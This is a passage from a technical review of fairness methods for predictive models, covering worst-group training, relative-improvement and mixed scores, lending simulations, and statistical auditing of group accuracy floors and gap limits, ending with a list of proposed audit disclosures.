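The broadest medical test of these methods is *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which used records from three databases, with 212,140, 21,139 and 30,680 patients. The largest database supplied three tasks: predicting death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days, and readmission within 30 days. The other two supplied one task each, predicting death in hospital from intensive-care data.

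They grouped patients by age, by sex, and by race and ethnicity. For each grouping, they compared ordinary training on all patients with four alternatives:

- a separate model for each group
- training batches with equal numbers from each group
- ordinary training, but keeping the model with the best worst-group result
- five versions of group DRO, including ones that adjust for how common the outcome is or for group size

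With few exceptions, no alternative did better than ordinary training in average loss, AUC or how closely predicted risks matched actual ones, either for individual groups or for the worst one.

In the detailed results for deaths in the largest database, the exceptions were small. The ordinary model's AUC was 0.85 for women and 0.78 for men, and ranged from 0.73 to 0.89 across age groups. Choosing the model with the best worst-group AUC raised the overall AUC by about 0.007, but the worst group's AUC didn't improve and the predicted risks became less accurate. Balanced batches reduced the error in predicted risks for Black patients from 0.0065 to about 0.0030. When age defined the groups, group DRO made predictions worse, particularly for younger patients.

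Pfohl and colleagues conclude that improving results for a group may require more data or less noisy data. They don't measure accuracy, which would be uninformative here because a model that predicted no deaths would be about 98% accurate.

Later studies mostly agree. In the image benchmark by Tan and colleagues, group DRO left both groups worse off on most datasets. *OxonFair* suggests this happens because an ordinary model may already have the lowest possible worst-group error, so a minimax method finds the same solution. The two methods' results differ more when the groups combine a demographic trait with the true label, such as women who are ill, because ordinary training can fit a rare label poorly. According to the survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), better results for the worst group may not narrow the gap between groups, although some of the studies it covers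 found that both improved together.

### Maximin relative improvement

Minimax fairness compares groups by their errors, even when one group is much harder to predict. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, instead compare how much of its possible improvement each group receives:

ρ_g(f) = (R_g(t) − R_g(f)) / (R_g(t) − R_g(f*_g))

R_g is the average loss for group g, and f*_g is the best available model for that group alone. The starting point t is a trivial predictor, which predicts the average value or the most common label for everyone. A group scores 100% if the model is as good as the group's best model, 0% if it is only as good as the trivial predictor, and less than 0% if it is worse. The method chooses the model whose lowest group score is highest.

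If the trivial predictor is among the available models, choosing the model with the highest minimum score leaves no group worse off than under the trivial predictor. The trivial predictor scores 0% for every group, so the highest minimum is at least 0%.

This protection is weaker than the no-harm condition, which compares each group with a model trained for accuracy. In the screening example, clearing everyone is 80% accurate, so the theorem would allow group A's accuracy to fall from 94% to 80%. The accuracy-trained model can't always be used as the starting point, because the formula divides by zero if that model is already the best one for some group, as model 1 is for the larger group.

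Minimax regret, a related method, minimises the largest of any group's shortfall from its own best result, R_g(f) − R_g(f*_g). An example from North Dakota shows that it has no such protection. The task was to predict workers' incomes from their ages, which were about ten times as informative for non-white workers as for white workers.

| Method | White workers' relative improvement | Non-white workers' relative improvement |
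|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | −74% | 82% |
| Maximin relative improvement | 57% | 57% |

Suppose using age could improve predictions by up to 1 unit for white workers and 10 units for non-white workers. Minimax regret leaves white workers 1.74 units short of their best result and non-white workers 1.8 units short. These shortfalls are almost equal, which is the goal of the method, but white workers' predictions are worse than if the model had ignored age.

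Groups often differ widely in how much they can improve. Han, Banerjee and Sun examined 400 combinations of US state, grouping and input feature. In 26% of them, one group's possible improvement was more than twice the other's.

They derive their method from bargaining theory, in which the groups negotiate over a shared model and fall back on the trivial predictor if they can't agree. Among the bargaining rules they compare, theirs is the only one for two groups that satisfies four conditions:

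- No other model is better for one group without being worse for another.
- Swapping the groups' labels makes no difference.
- Changing the units of one group's loss makes no difference.
- Adding models to the choice doesn't hurt a group, as long as the other group's best possible result stays the same.

They don't claim that these conditions suit every case. Equal relative improvement can still leave a group with poor predictions, because 57% of a small possible improvement is small. The score is also hard to estimate for such groups. By their error bound, a group with a tenth as much possible improvement as another needs about 100 times as much data for the same precision.

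### Scores that mix level and gap

Maheshwari and colleagues propose α-intersectional fairness, a weighted average of the worst group's error and the relative difference between groups. The error has weight α and the difference has weight 1 − α, so lower scores are better. The researchers recommend α = 0.75 when errors harm some groups more than others, 0.25 when similar treatment is the priority, and 0.5 by default.

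Even the highest of these values can lead to levelling down. Suppose the relative difference for the five models is defined as one minus the ratio of the best group's error to the worst group's. The default α = 0.5 selects model 5, with accuracies of 80% and 79%, and α = 0.75 selects model 4, with 87% and 84%. Model 3 is better for both groups but is selected only when α is above about 0.89.

The same paper tested four fairness methods on text and image datasets, with groups that combined up to four attributes. As the number of attributes rose, results for the worst group got worse under every method, and the advantage over ordinary training mostly disappeared. On CelebA, one method, FairGrad, raised the false positive rate from 8% to 14% for the best group and from 36% to 39% for the worst. Differential fairness still improved slightly, because it depends only on the ratio between groups.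 These rates are better evidence than the paper's combined scores, because the printed formula for those scores gives equal groups the largest relative penalty. This contradicts the paper's worked example, and the published CelebA scores appear to follow the printed formula.

Biswas, Kermarrec and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Decentralized Learning*, propose a "fair accuracy" score:

λ × (average of the groups' accuracies) + (1 − λ) × (1 − gap)

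One paper studies computers that train a model together without sharing their data. In one test, 30 computers had ordinary photographs and two had the same kind of photographs turned upside down. The paper sets λ to 2/3 and describes this as slightly favouring accurate models.

With two groups, however, the best group's weight in this score is 1.5λ − 1, which is zero when λ = 2/3. The score then depends only on the worst group:

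1/3 + 2/3 × (worst group's accuracy)

The published results match this formula. The researchers' method had a minority accuracy of 60.0% and a fair accuracy score of 73.3%, while the next best method had 52.6% and 68.4%. A model with 60% accuracy for one group would also score 73.3% whether its accuracy for the other group was 60% or 100%. With three groups, λ = 2/3 gives the best group a negative weight, so lowering that group's accuracy raises the score.

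### Methods that don't need group data

The methods described so far all require the developer to know which group each training example belongs to. *Alpha and Prejudice* requires only the size of the smallest group. If every group makes up at least 20% of 1,000 people, no group's average loss can exceed the average of the 200 largest losses, so lowering that average lowers the upper limit on every group's average loss.

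The limit can be very loose. Model 1 makes 96 errors per 1,000 people, so the 200 people with the largest losses could include all 96, an error rate of 48%, while the smaller group's actual error rate is 20%. If each prediction counts only as right or wrong, the limit depends only on the total number of errors, and lowering it is the same as raising overall accuracy. The method can do more than that only because training losses also reflect how confident each prediction was.

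Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior*, make losses as similar as possible across individuals while capping the average loss, without using any information about groups. This reduced differences between groups in regression, but usually not in classification, partly because the variance of right-or-wrong errors depends only on overall accuracy. A developer who has to meet a limit on the gap between groups still needs group data to check it.

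### Effects after decisions change people's circumstances

The choice between narrowing the gap and helping the worst-off group can also affect later results. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, study a lender whose decisions change applicants' credit scores. The lender minimises

(1 − λ) × its own loss + λ × unfairness,

where unfairness is either the difference between two groups' rejection rates (the egalitarian version) or the higher of the two rates (the worst-off-first version).

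Raising λ never lowers the worst-off group's acceptance rate under either version. Under the egalitarian version, it can lower the other group's rate, because rejecting more of that group's members narrows the gap. Under the worst-off-first version, it never does, because those rejections would cost the lender money without helping anyone. A weighted penalty and minimax fairness differ in the same way.

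The researchers simulated 500,000 applicants using US credit data, with Black applicants as the disadvantaged group. Repaying a loan raised an applicant's score by 75 points, defaulting lowered it by 150 and being rejected lowered it by 50. The worst-off-first and egalitarian versions both lowered the cut-off for Black applicants. The cut-off for white applicants stayed near 600 under the worst-off-first version but rose to 700 under the egalitarian version when λ was close to 0.4.

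Under the worst-off-first version, a small weight on fairness reduced the lender's later loss, because some of the newly accepted applicants repaid and became better customers. Under the egalitarian version, the loss from rejecting more white applicants, who made up 88% of the total, outweighed this benefit, and the lender's later loss was lowest with no weight on fairness.

In the worst-off-first version, every weight below a certain threshold was worse than some higher weight, which was at least as good for both the lender and the worst-off group and better for one of them. The threshold was about 0.09 when repayment raised scores by 37.5 points, 0.19 when it raised them by 75, and 0.27 when it raised them by 150.

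In another simulation, applicants' scores could only fall, and only after a default. Accepting more Black applicants made the lender's later decisions more accurate, but only because those who defaulted became easier to reject correctly. A group's accuracy can therefore rise above a floor because earlier decisions harmed its members. The analysis covers only one round of decisions and assumes a separate cut-off for each group, which may be illegal in lending.

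### The methods compared

In the table, lowering the best group's accuracy "for nothing" means no other group gains. The last row assumes the developer maximises overall accuracy within the two constraints.

| Method | Can it lower the best group's accuracy for nothing? | Does it guarantee the worst group a level? | What does the developer set? | Does training need group data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
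| Weighted penalty | Yes, if μ exceeds the best group's share | No | μ | Yes |
| Minimax fairness, limited to the frontier | No | No, only the best level available | Nothing in the objective | Yes |
| Cap on every group's error | No | Yes, 1 − γ | γ | Yes |
| Group DRO | Yes, if models tie on the worst group | No, only the best level available | Regularisation | Yes |
| Maximin relative improvement | Not with two groups; with more, ties need a further rule | Only the trivial predictor's level | The trivial predictor | Yes |
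| α-intersectional fairness | Yes, unless α is high enough | No | α | Yes |
| Fair accuracy, two groups | Yes, if λ is 2/3 or less | No | λ | Yes |
| Average of the largest losses | Yes | Only a loose limit on its loss | Smallest group's share | No |
| Similar losses for everyone | Yes | No | Cap on average loss | No |
| Floor and gap limit | Yes, but only down to τ | Yes, τ − δ | τ and δ | Yes, unless the developer chooses among finished models |

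## Checking that the constraints hold

A test set gives only an estimate of each group's accuracy, so a model can appear to meet or miss the minimum accuracy and the gap limit by chance. To check the constraints, a developer needs labelled cases that were not used to train or choose the model.

Suppose the model is right for 91% of 800 people in the larger group and 86% of 200 people in the smaller one. The standard error of an accuracy A measured on n people is √(A(1 − A)/n), which gives about 1.0 point for the larger group and 2.5 points for the smaller. The observed gap is 5 points, with a standard error of √(1.01² + 2.45²), or about 2.65 points. The 95% interval is therefore 5 ± 5.2 points, or −0.2 to 10.2.

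The developer checks the gap limit against the one-sided 95% upper bound on the gap, which is 5 + 1.645 × 2.65, or about 9.4 points. The developer can therefore certify a limit of 10 points but not one of 8. The accuracy floor is checked against the lower bound on the larger group's accuracy, which is 89.3% and supports a floor of 89% but not 90%.

If the observed accuracies stayed the same, about 520 people in the smaller group would be enough to certify the 8-point limit, and about 2,200 in the larger group would be enough for the 90% floor. With the original sample, a model with true accuracies of 91% and 86% would pass the 10-point test only about 59% of the time because of sampling chance.

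The developer doesn't need a stricter standard for each test when testing two constraints. To pass both tests, a model that violates either constraint must pass one it should fail, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

These approximate formulas work poorly for very small groups. If the model is right for all ten members of a group, the formula gives a standard error of zero. In simulations in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), nominal 95% intervals based on the same kind of approximation contained the true value 91.4% of the time for groups of 10 and 95.6% for groups of 200. Exact binomial calculations are safer for small groups.

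### Why the observed gap is often wrong

With many groups, the best observed accuracy is partly good luck and the worst is partly bad luck, so the observed gap between them tends to exceed the true gap. Suppose a model is exactly 86% accurate for each of ten groups, and the test set has 200 people from each. The highest and lowest of the ten estimates will be 3.08 standard errors apart on average, or about 7.5 percentage points, although the true gap is zero.

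The best group's measured accuracy is too high for the same reason. In this example it would average 89.8%, so the model would often appear to meet an 89% floor even though its true accuracy is below 89% for every group. Choosing the reference group in advance avoids this problem because the developer then tests only one group against the floor.

Lum, Zhang and Bower simulated 5,000 people divided equally into 5 to 150 groups in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022). All six summary measures they tried, including the highest accuracy minus the lowest, overstated the true differences between groups, and the error grew with the number of groups. A developer who compared 15 age groups and 40 language groups could wrongly conclude that the model's accuracy varied more by language.

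The bootstrap, a common way to calculate intervals, doesn't solve this because it repeatedly draws new samples from the test data, which adds a second round of noise to the noise already in the data. In one simulation, 100 groups all had a true accuracy of 80%, and the ordinary bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups never contained the true value of zero. Lum and colleagues subtract an estimate of both rounds of noise. Across four scenarios, their corrected intervals contained the true value 93% to 99.7% of the time. On the Adult census data, the uncorrected intervals suggested clear differences in recall by race and by age, but the corrected intervals included zero.

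To check whether the largest gap is within a limit, which a variance doesn't show, the developer can calculate an upper bound on the difference in accuracy between each pair of groups and require every bound to be below the limit. With ten groups of 200 people at 86% accuracy, each bound is 5.7 points above the observed difference, so the model would fail a 5-point limit even if all ten observed accuracies were identical. If the groups' true accuracies were equal, the developer would need roughly 1,400 people per group for the model to have an even chance of passing.

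Choosing among many models has the opposite effect and makes the gap look too small. Suppose a developer tests 100 models on the original 800 and 200 people, and every model has a true gap of 5 points. If the errors in the estimates were independent, the chance that at least one model showed a gap of less than half a point would be about 93%. Models tested on the same people tend to share errors, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it, so the chosen model still needs to be tested on new people.

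### Two burdens of proof

When the interval includes the limit, someone still has to decide whether to use the model. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, describe two rules for a requirement that every group's accuracy reach a level c. The "optimist" presumes that the model is adequate and rejects it only if, for some group,

A_g + 1.64 × SE_g < c.

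The "pessimist" presumes that it is inadequate and accepts it only if, for every group,

A_g − 1.64 × SE_g > c.

SE_g is the standard error of group g's accuracy. A floor of τ for the best group and a gap limit of δ guarantee every group an accuracy of at least τ − δ, so with a 90% floor and a 5-point limit, c is 85%. The table applies both rules to a single group, using exact binomial calculations.

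| People in the group | Correct predictions | Presumed adequate | Presumed inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 (100%) | Passes | Fails |
| 20 | 14 (70%) | Passes | Fails |
| 200 | 140 (70%) | Fails | Fails |
| 200 | 172 (86%) | Passes | Fails |
| 4,000 | 3,440 (86%) | Passes | Passes |

Presuming that the model is adequate gives small groups little protection, since a model that is wrong for 6 of 20 people still passes. Presuming that it is inadequate protects them but can block a good model, because at this level no group with fewer than 19 people can pass, even if the model makes no mistakes.

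The rules also create different incentives. A developer whose model is presumed inadequate needs more test data on small groups to show that it is adequate, while one whose model is presumed adequate has a reason not to collect them, because they might reveal a problem. Himmelreich and colleagues looked for this disincentive on 18 datasets by training models on growing shares of the group that determined the result. Scores under both rules tended to rise as the data grew. This is weak evidence against the concern, because they varied the amount of training data and scored the models partly on data used in training. A developer with a finished model could still gain by not testing it.

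They also criticise a third approach, which multiplies each group's gap by its share of the data. Suppose the limit on this product is 0.01, and a model is 85% accurate overall but 15% accurate for a group that makes up 1% of the data. The product is 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.007, so the model passes. If the developer collects more data and the group's share rises to 2%, the product rises to 0.014 and the same model fails.

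If the model is presumed adequate, testing many groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. When 20 separate groups all have a true accuracy of exactly 85%, the chance that at least one fails by bad luck is about 64%. Dividing the 5% error rate by the number of groups corrects this, but makes real problems in small groups even harder to detect. If the model is instead presumed inadequate, no correction is needed, because every group has to pass.

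A developer can also call a group's result unresolved when the evidence is inconclusive. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes a limit past which the statistical uncertainty is larger than the disparity itself. Audits of groups defined by several attributes can reach this limit quickly, because each added attribute makes the groups smaller and their estimates noisier. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how extreme a group's results must be, at each group size, for a test to show a disparity. For a group of only a few people, even the most extreme results may not be enough.

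Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, point out that an audit can report no disparity because none exists, because it examined the wrong features, or because the group was too small to reveal one, and the printed result looks the same in each case. They audited simulated models for 16 diseases, with patients grouped in 15 ways, such as by income or insurance. The size of the gap correlated moderately with how often the audit found a significant disparity (a rank correlation of 0.56). Dividing the gap by the smallest gap the test could reliably detect raised the correlation to 0.78.

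For groups large enough to test, it seems better to presume that a medical model is inadequate until testing shows otherwise. For smaller groups, "unresolved" is more honest than "adequate" or "inadequate", provided the developer then collects more data or limits the model's use.

### Tests that need fewer labels

Combining attributes quickly produces too many groups to test separately. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 groups, and 20 give more than a million. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) proves that when groups are equally common, the number of random samples needed to find the largest gap between any group and the average is proportional to the number of groups.

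Their alternative uses conditional value-at-risk, a measure from finance that averages the worst outcomes instead of taking only the single worst. For example, it can average the gaps of the worst-treated groups that together make up 10% of the total weight. The required sample size grows with the square root of the number of groups, so testing 100 times as many groups requires about ten times as many people.

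The saving comes from a weaker guarantee. If a model is 40 points less accurate for a group with 1% of the weight and equally accurate for all others, the average gap over the worst 10% of the weight is about 4 points. A test for gaps of at least 10 points could easily miss this group. The test also distinguishes perfect equality from a gap above a threshold, so passing it doesn't certify that a gap is within a limit.

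According to Monteiro Paes and colleagues, a test for a largest gap of 0.1 can handle at most about 200,000 groups with 50,000 samples, and the relaxed test can handle at most about 39 million. Both figures allow an error rate of 45%, which is barely better than guessing. These are upper limits for any possible test, so they don't show that a test would work with that many groups. In the simulations, the relaxed test did well with a few hundred samples and 1,024 groups, but the disparity was easy to find because a fifth of the groups had a positive-prediction rate of 5% and the rest had 50%.

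Another approach uses unlabelled cases. In medicine, experts may need several minutes to label one image or patient record, while the model can score thousands more without labels. Gao and Gronsbell (2026), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, use both:

1. Experts label a random sample of cases that the model hasn't trained on.
2. In each group, the auditor uses this sample to learn how the true label depends on the model's score and on other information, such as age.
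3. The auditor estimates the probability of each label for the unlabelled cases.
4. The auditor uses these probabilities to calculate each group's accuracy and the gap.

They tested the method on a model that detects depression from hospital discharge summaries, using 872 labelled patients and 28,766 unlabelled ones. The method estimated the differences in true positive rate and false positive rate between white and non-white patients, and reduced the variance of each estimate by at least 43.5%. If it reduced the variance of the accuracy gap in the opening example by as much, the gap's upper bound would fall from 9.4 points to about 8.3, still just above the 8-point limit.

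The method assumes that the cases to be labelled are chosen at random. If doctors label mainly the difficult cases, the auditor has to correct for that. In simulations, an older method that made stronger assumptions about the scores gave narrow intervals that could be badly wrong. In one case, its 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time with 400 labelled cases, and less than 40% of the time with 1,000.

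### Missing group data and combined groups

Tomar studied how audits change when some people's race and sex are unknown. The audit covered predictions of income, employment, public health insurance and residential moves, using data from all 50 US states. It compared ordinary training with four fairness methods across 560 combinations of task, data split and random seed. Some runs hid the demographic labels for a random 20% to 100% of people. Others hid them more often for people outside a majority combination of race and sex.

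The study found 31,154 cases in which a method narrowed a gap between races or between sexes by at least one point. In 65.6% of these cases, accuracy for the worst-off combination of race and sex fell by at least half a point. An audit that reported race and sex separately would have shown only the improvement.

Part of this is noise, because the same thing happened in 41.7% of comparable cases when Tomar reran ordinary training with another seed. The result also depends partly on the measure. The table shows separately how often the worst-off combination lost at least half a point of accuracy and at least half a point of balanced accuracy, which gives positive and negative cases equal weight.

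| Method | Accuracy fell (% of cases) | Balanced accuracy fell (% of cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, rerun | 41.7 | 38.7 |
| All fairness methods | 65.6 | 50.5 |
| Separate cut-offs for equalised odds | 93.0 | 69.7 |
| Blending examples within demographic groups | 57.9 | 38.2 |
| Blending examples from different states and years | 25.5 | 32.3 |
| Reweighting | 26.7 | 23.4 |

The result is weaker under balanced accuracy than under ordinary accuracy, but it remains. Among cases with a loss, the median loss fell from 8.0 points to 4.2. A broader count, which includes cases where the gap between combined groups widened, fell from 69.9% to 56.5%, against baselines of 55.0% and 50.2% respectively. Only separate cut-offs remained far above the baseline. Tomar says the other methods stayed below it, but blending within demographic groups did not under ordinary accuracy.

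When Tomar kept only the separate cut-offs that stayed within one point of the baseline model's overall accuracy, the broader rate fell from 94.2% to 61.7%. With 256 cases left, the lower rate is statistically indistinguishable from the 55.0% baseline.

In Tomar's study, hiding demographic labels changed the recommended method in 37.3% of comparisons, while rerunning the audit with complete labels and another seed changed it in 53.8%. The two figures aren't quite comparable because the reruns also used different samples of people. More importantly, Tomar hid the labels only from the fairness methods and measured the results with complete labels, so the study doesn't show that an auditor can measure gaps reliably without them.

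Inferring people's groups can introduce errors into the measured gap. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) shows that estimated disparities are wrong on average when the inferred probabilities of group membership are inaccurate, and gives a way to estimate a plausible range for the error. For example, suppose two equally large groups have accuracies of 91% and 86%, and a classifier puts a random 10% of each in the wrong group. The observed accuracies would be 90.5% and 86.5%, and the gap would shrink from 5 points to 4.

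### Biased labels and changed populations

All these tests depend on correct labels. In the screening example from the start, accuracy was 94% for group A and 86% for group B, and the model missed 60 ill people in group B. Suppose doctors had never diagnosed 40 of those 60 and had recorded them as healthy. The test would count these 40 errors as correct predictions, raising group B's accuracy to 90% and shrinking the gap from 8 points to 4. With a 92% floor for the best group and a 5-point gap limit, the model would pass when it should fail the gap limit. A larger sample with the same kind of records wouldn't reveal the mistake.

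Gao and Gronsbell describe a commercial system that helped guide care for millions of US patients. It used predicted healthcare costs as a stand-in for healthcare needs. Black patients had lower costs than equally ill white patients because of unequal access to care, so the system selected too few of them for extra help. Measuring accuracy against recorded costs would not have revealed this.

Measuring devices can cause similar errors. Roy and colleagues cite a study of intensive-care patients in which pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, missed dangerously low levels three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. A hospital that used those readings as the true labels would underestimate its model's errors for Black patients. The best check is to have experts relabel a random sample from each group, using a more reliable test where one exists.

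A model that passes can also fail later or in another hospital. In the screening example, 20% of each group is ill. If that rose to 40% and the model's error rates stayed the same, accuracy would fall from 94% to 93% for group A and from 86% to 82% for group B, widening the gap from 8 points to 11. Roy and colleagues describe a widely used sepsis model that, in an independent evaluation, was much worse at distinguishing patients with sepsis from others than its developer had reported. At the recommended alert level, it missed a large fraction of cases.

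Developers need to keep testing after deployment, but this is slow for small groups. If a hospital confirms 40 diagnoses a month in the smaller group, the standard error of that group's monthly accuracy is about 5.5 percentage points, so one month's results can't reliably show a 4-point fall.

A monitoring system can add up small changes over time and raise an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Roy and colleagues tested one on simulated patients and found that false alarms and missed changes depended much more on the particular set of patients than on the disease. A threshold tuned on one set didn't work reliably on another, so a hospital probably can't rely on the developer's threshold. Because all the patients were simulated, the results don't show how often such failures happen in practice.

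### What a report should disclose

According to Tomar, New York City's Local Law 144 already requires companies that use automated hiring tools to publish comparisons of selection rates by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these. Companies must also state how many people's groups are unknown. The city's rules let them leave out categories that make up less than 2% of the data.

Tomar proposes nine disclosures for fairness audits in general. The following list adapts them to a floor and a gap limit and adds the checks described above:

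- The floor, the gap limit and the reference group, with the reasons for choosing them and whether the developer fixed them before testing.
- Each group's accuracy under the baseline model and the final model, with its interval and the number of people tested.
- The lower bound on the reference group's accuracy and the upper bound on the gap.
- The burden of proof, the groups whose results are unresolved, and the smallest gap the test could reliably detect in each.
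- Each group's false positive and false negative rates.
- Results for combined groups, including which one is worst off and how often that changes between runs.
- Any groups left out, and the rule for leaving them out.
- Every model and method considered, the rule for choosing among them, and any that made identical predictions.
- How much the results and the choice of model change when the developer repeats the whole process with other random seeds.
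- How many people's group membership is missing or inferred, and whether this is more common in some groups.
- The source of the labels, and the results of any independent check of their accuracy in each group.
- When and where the test data were collected, how often the developer will repeat the tests after deployment, and what result would lead to withdrawing the model.
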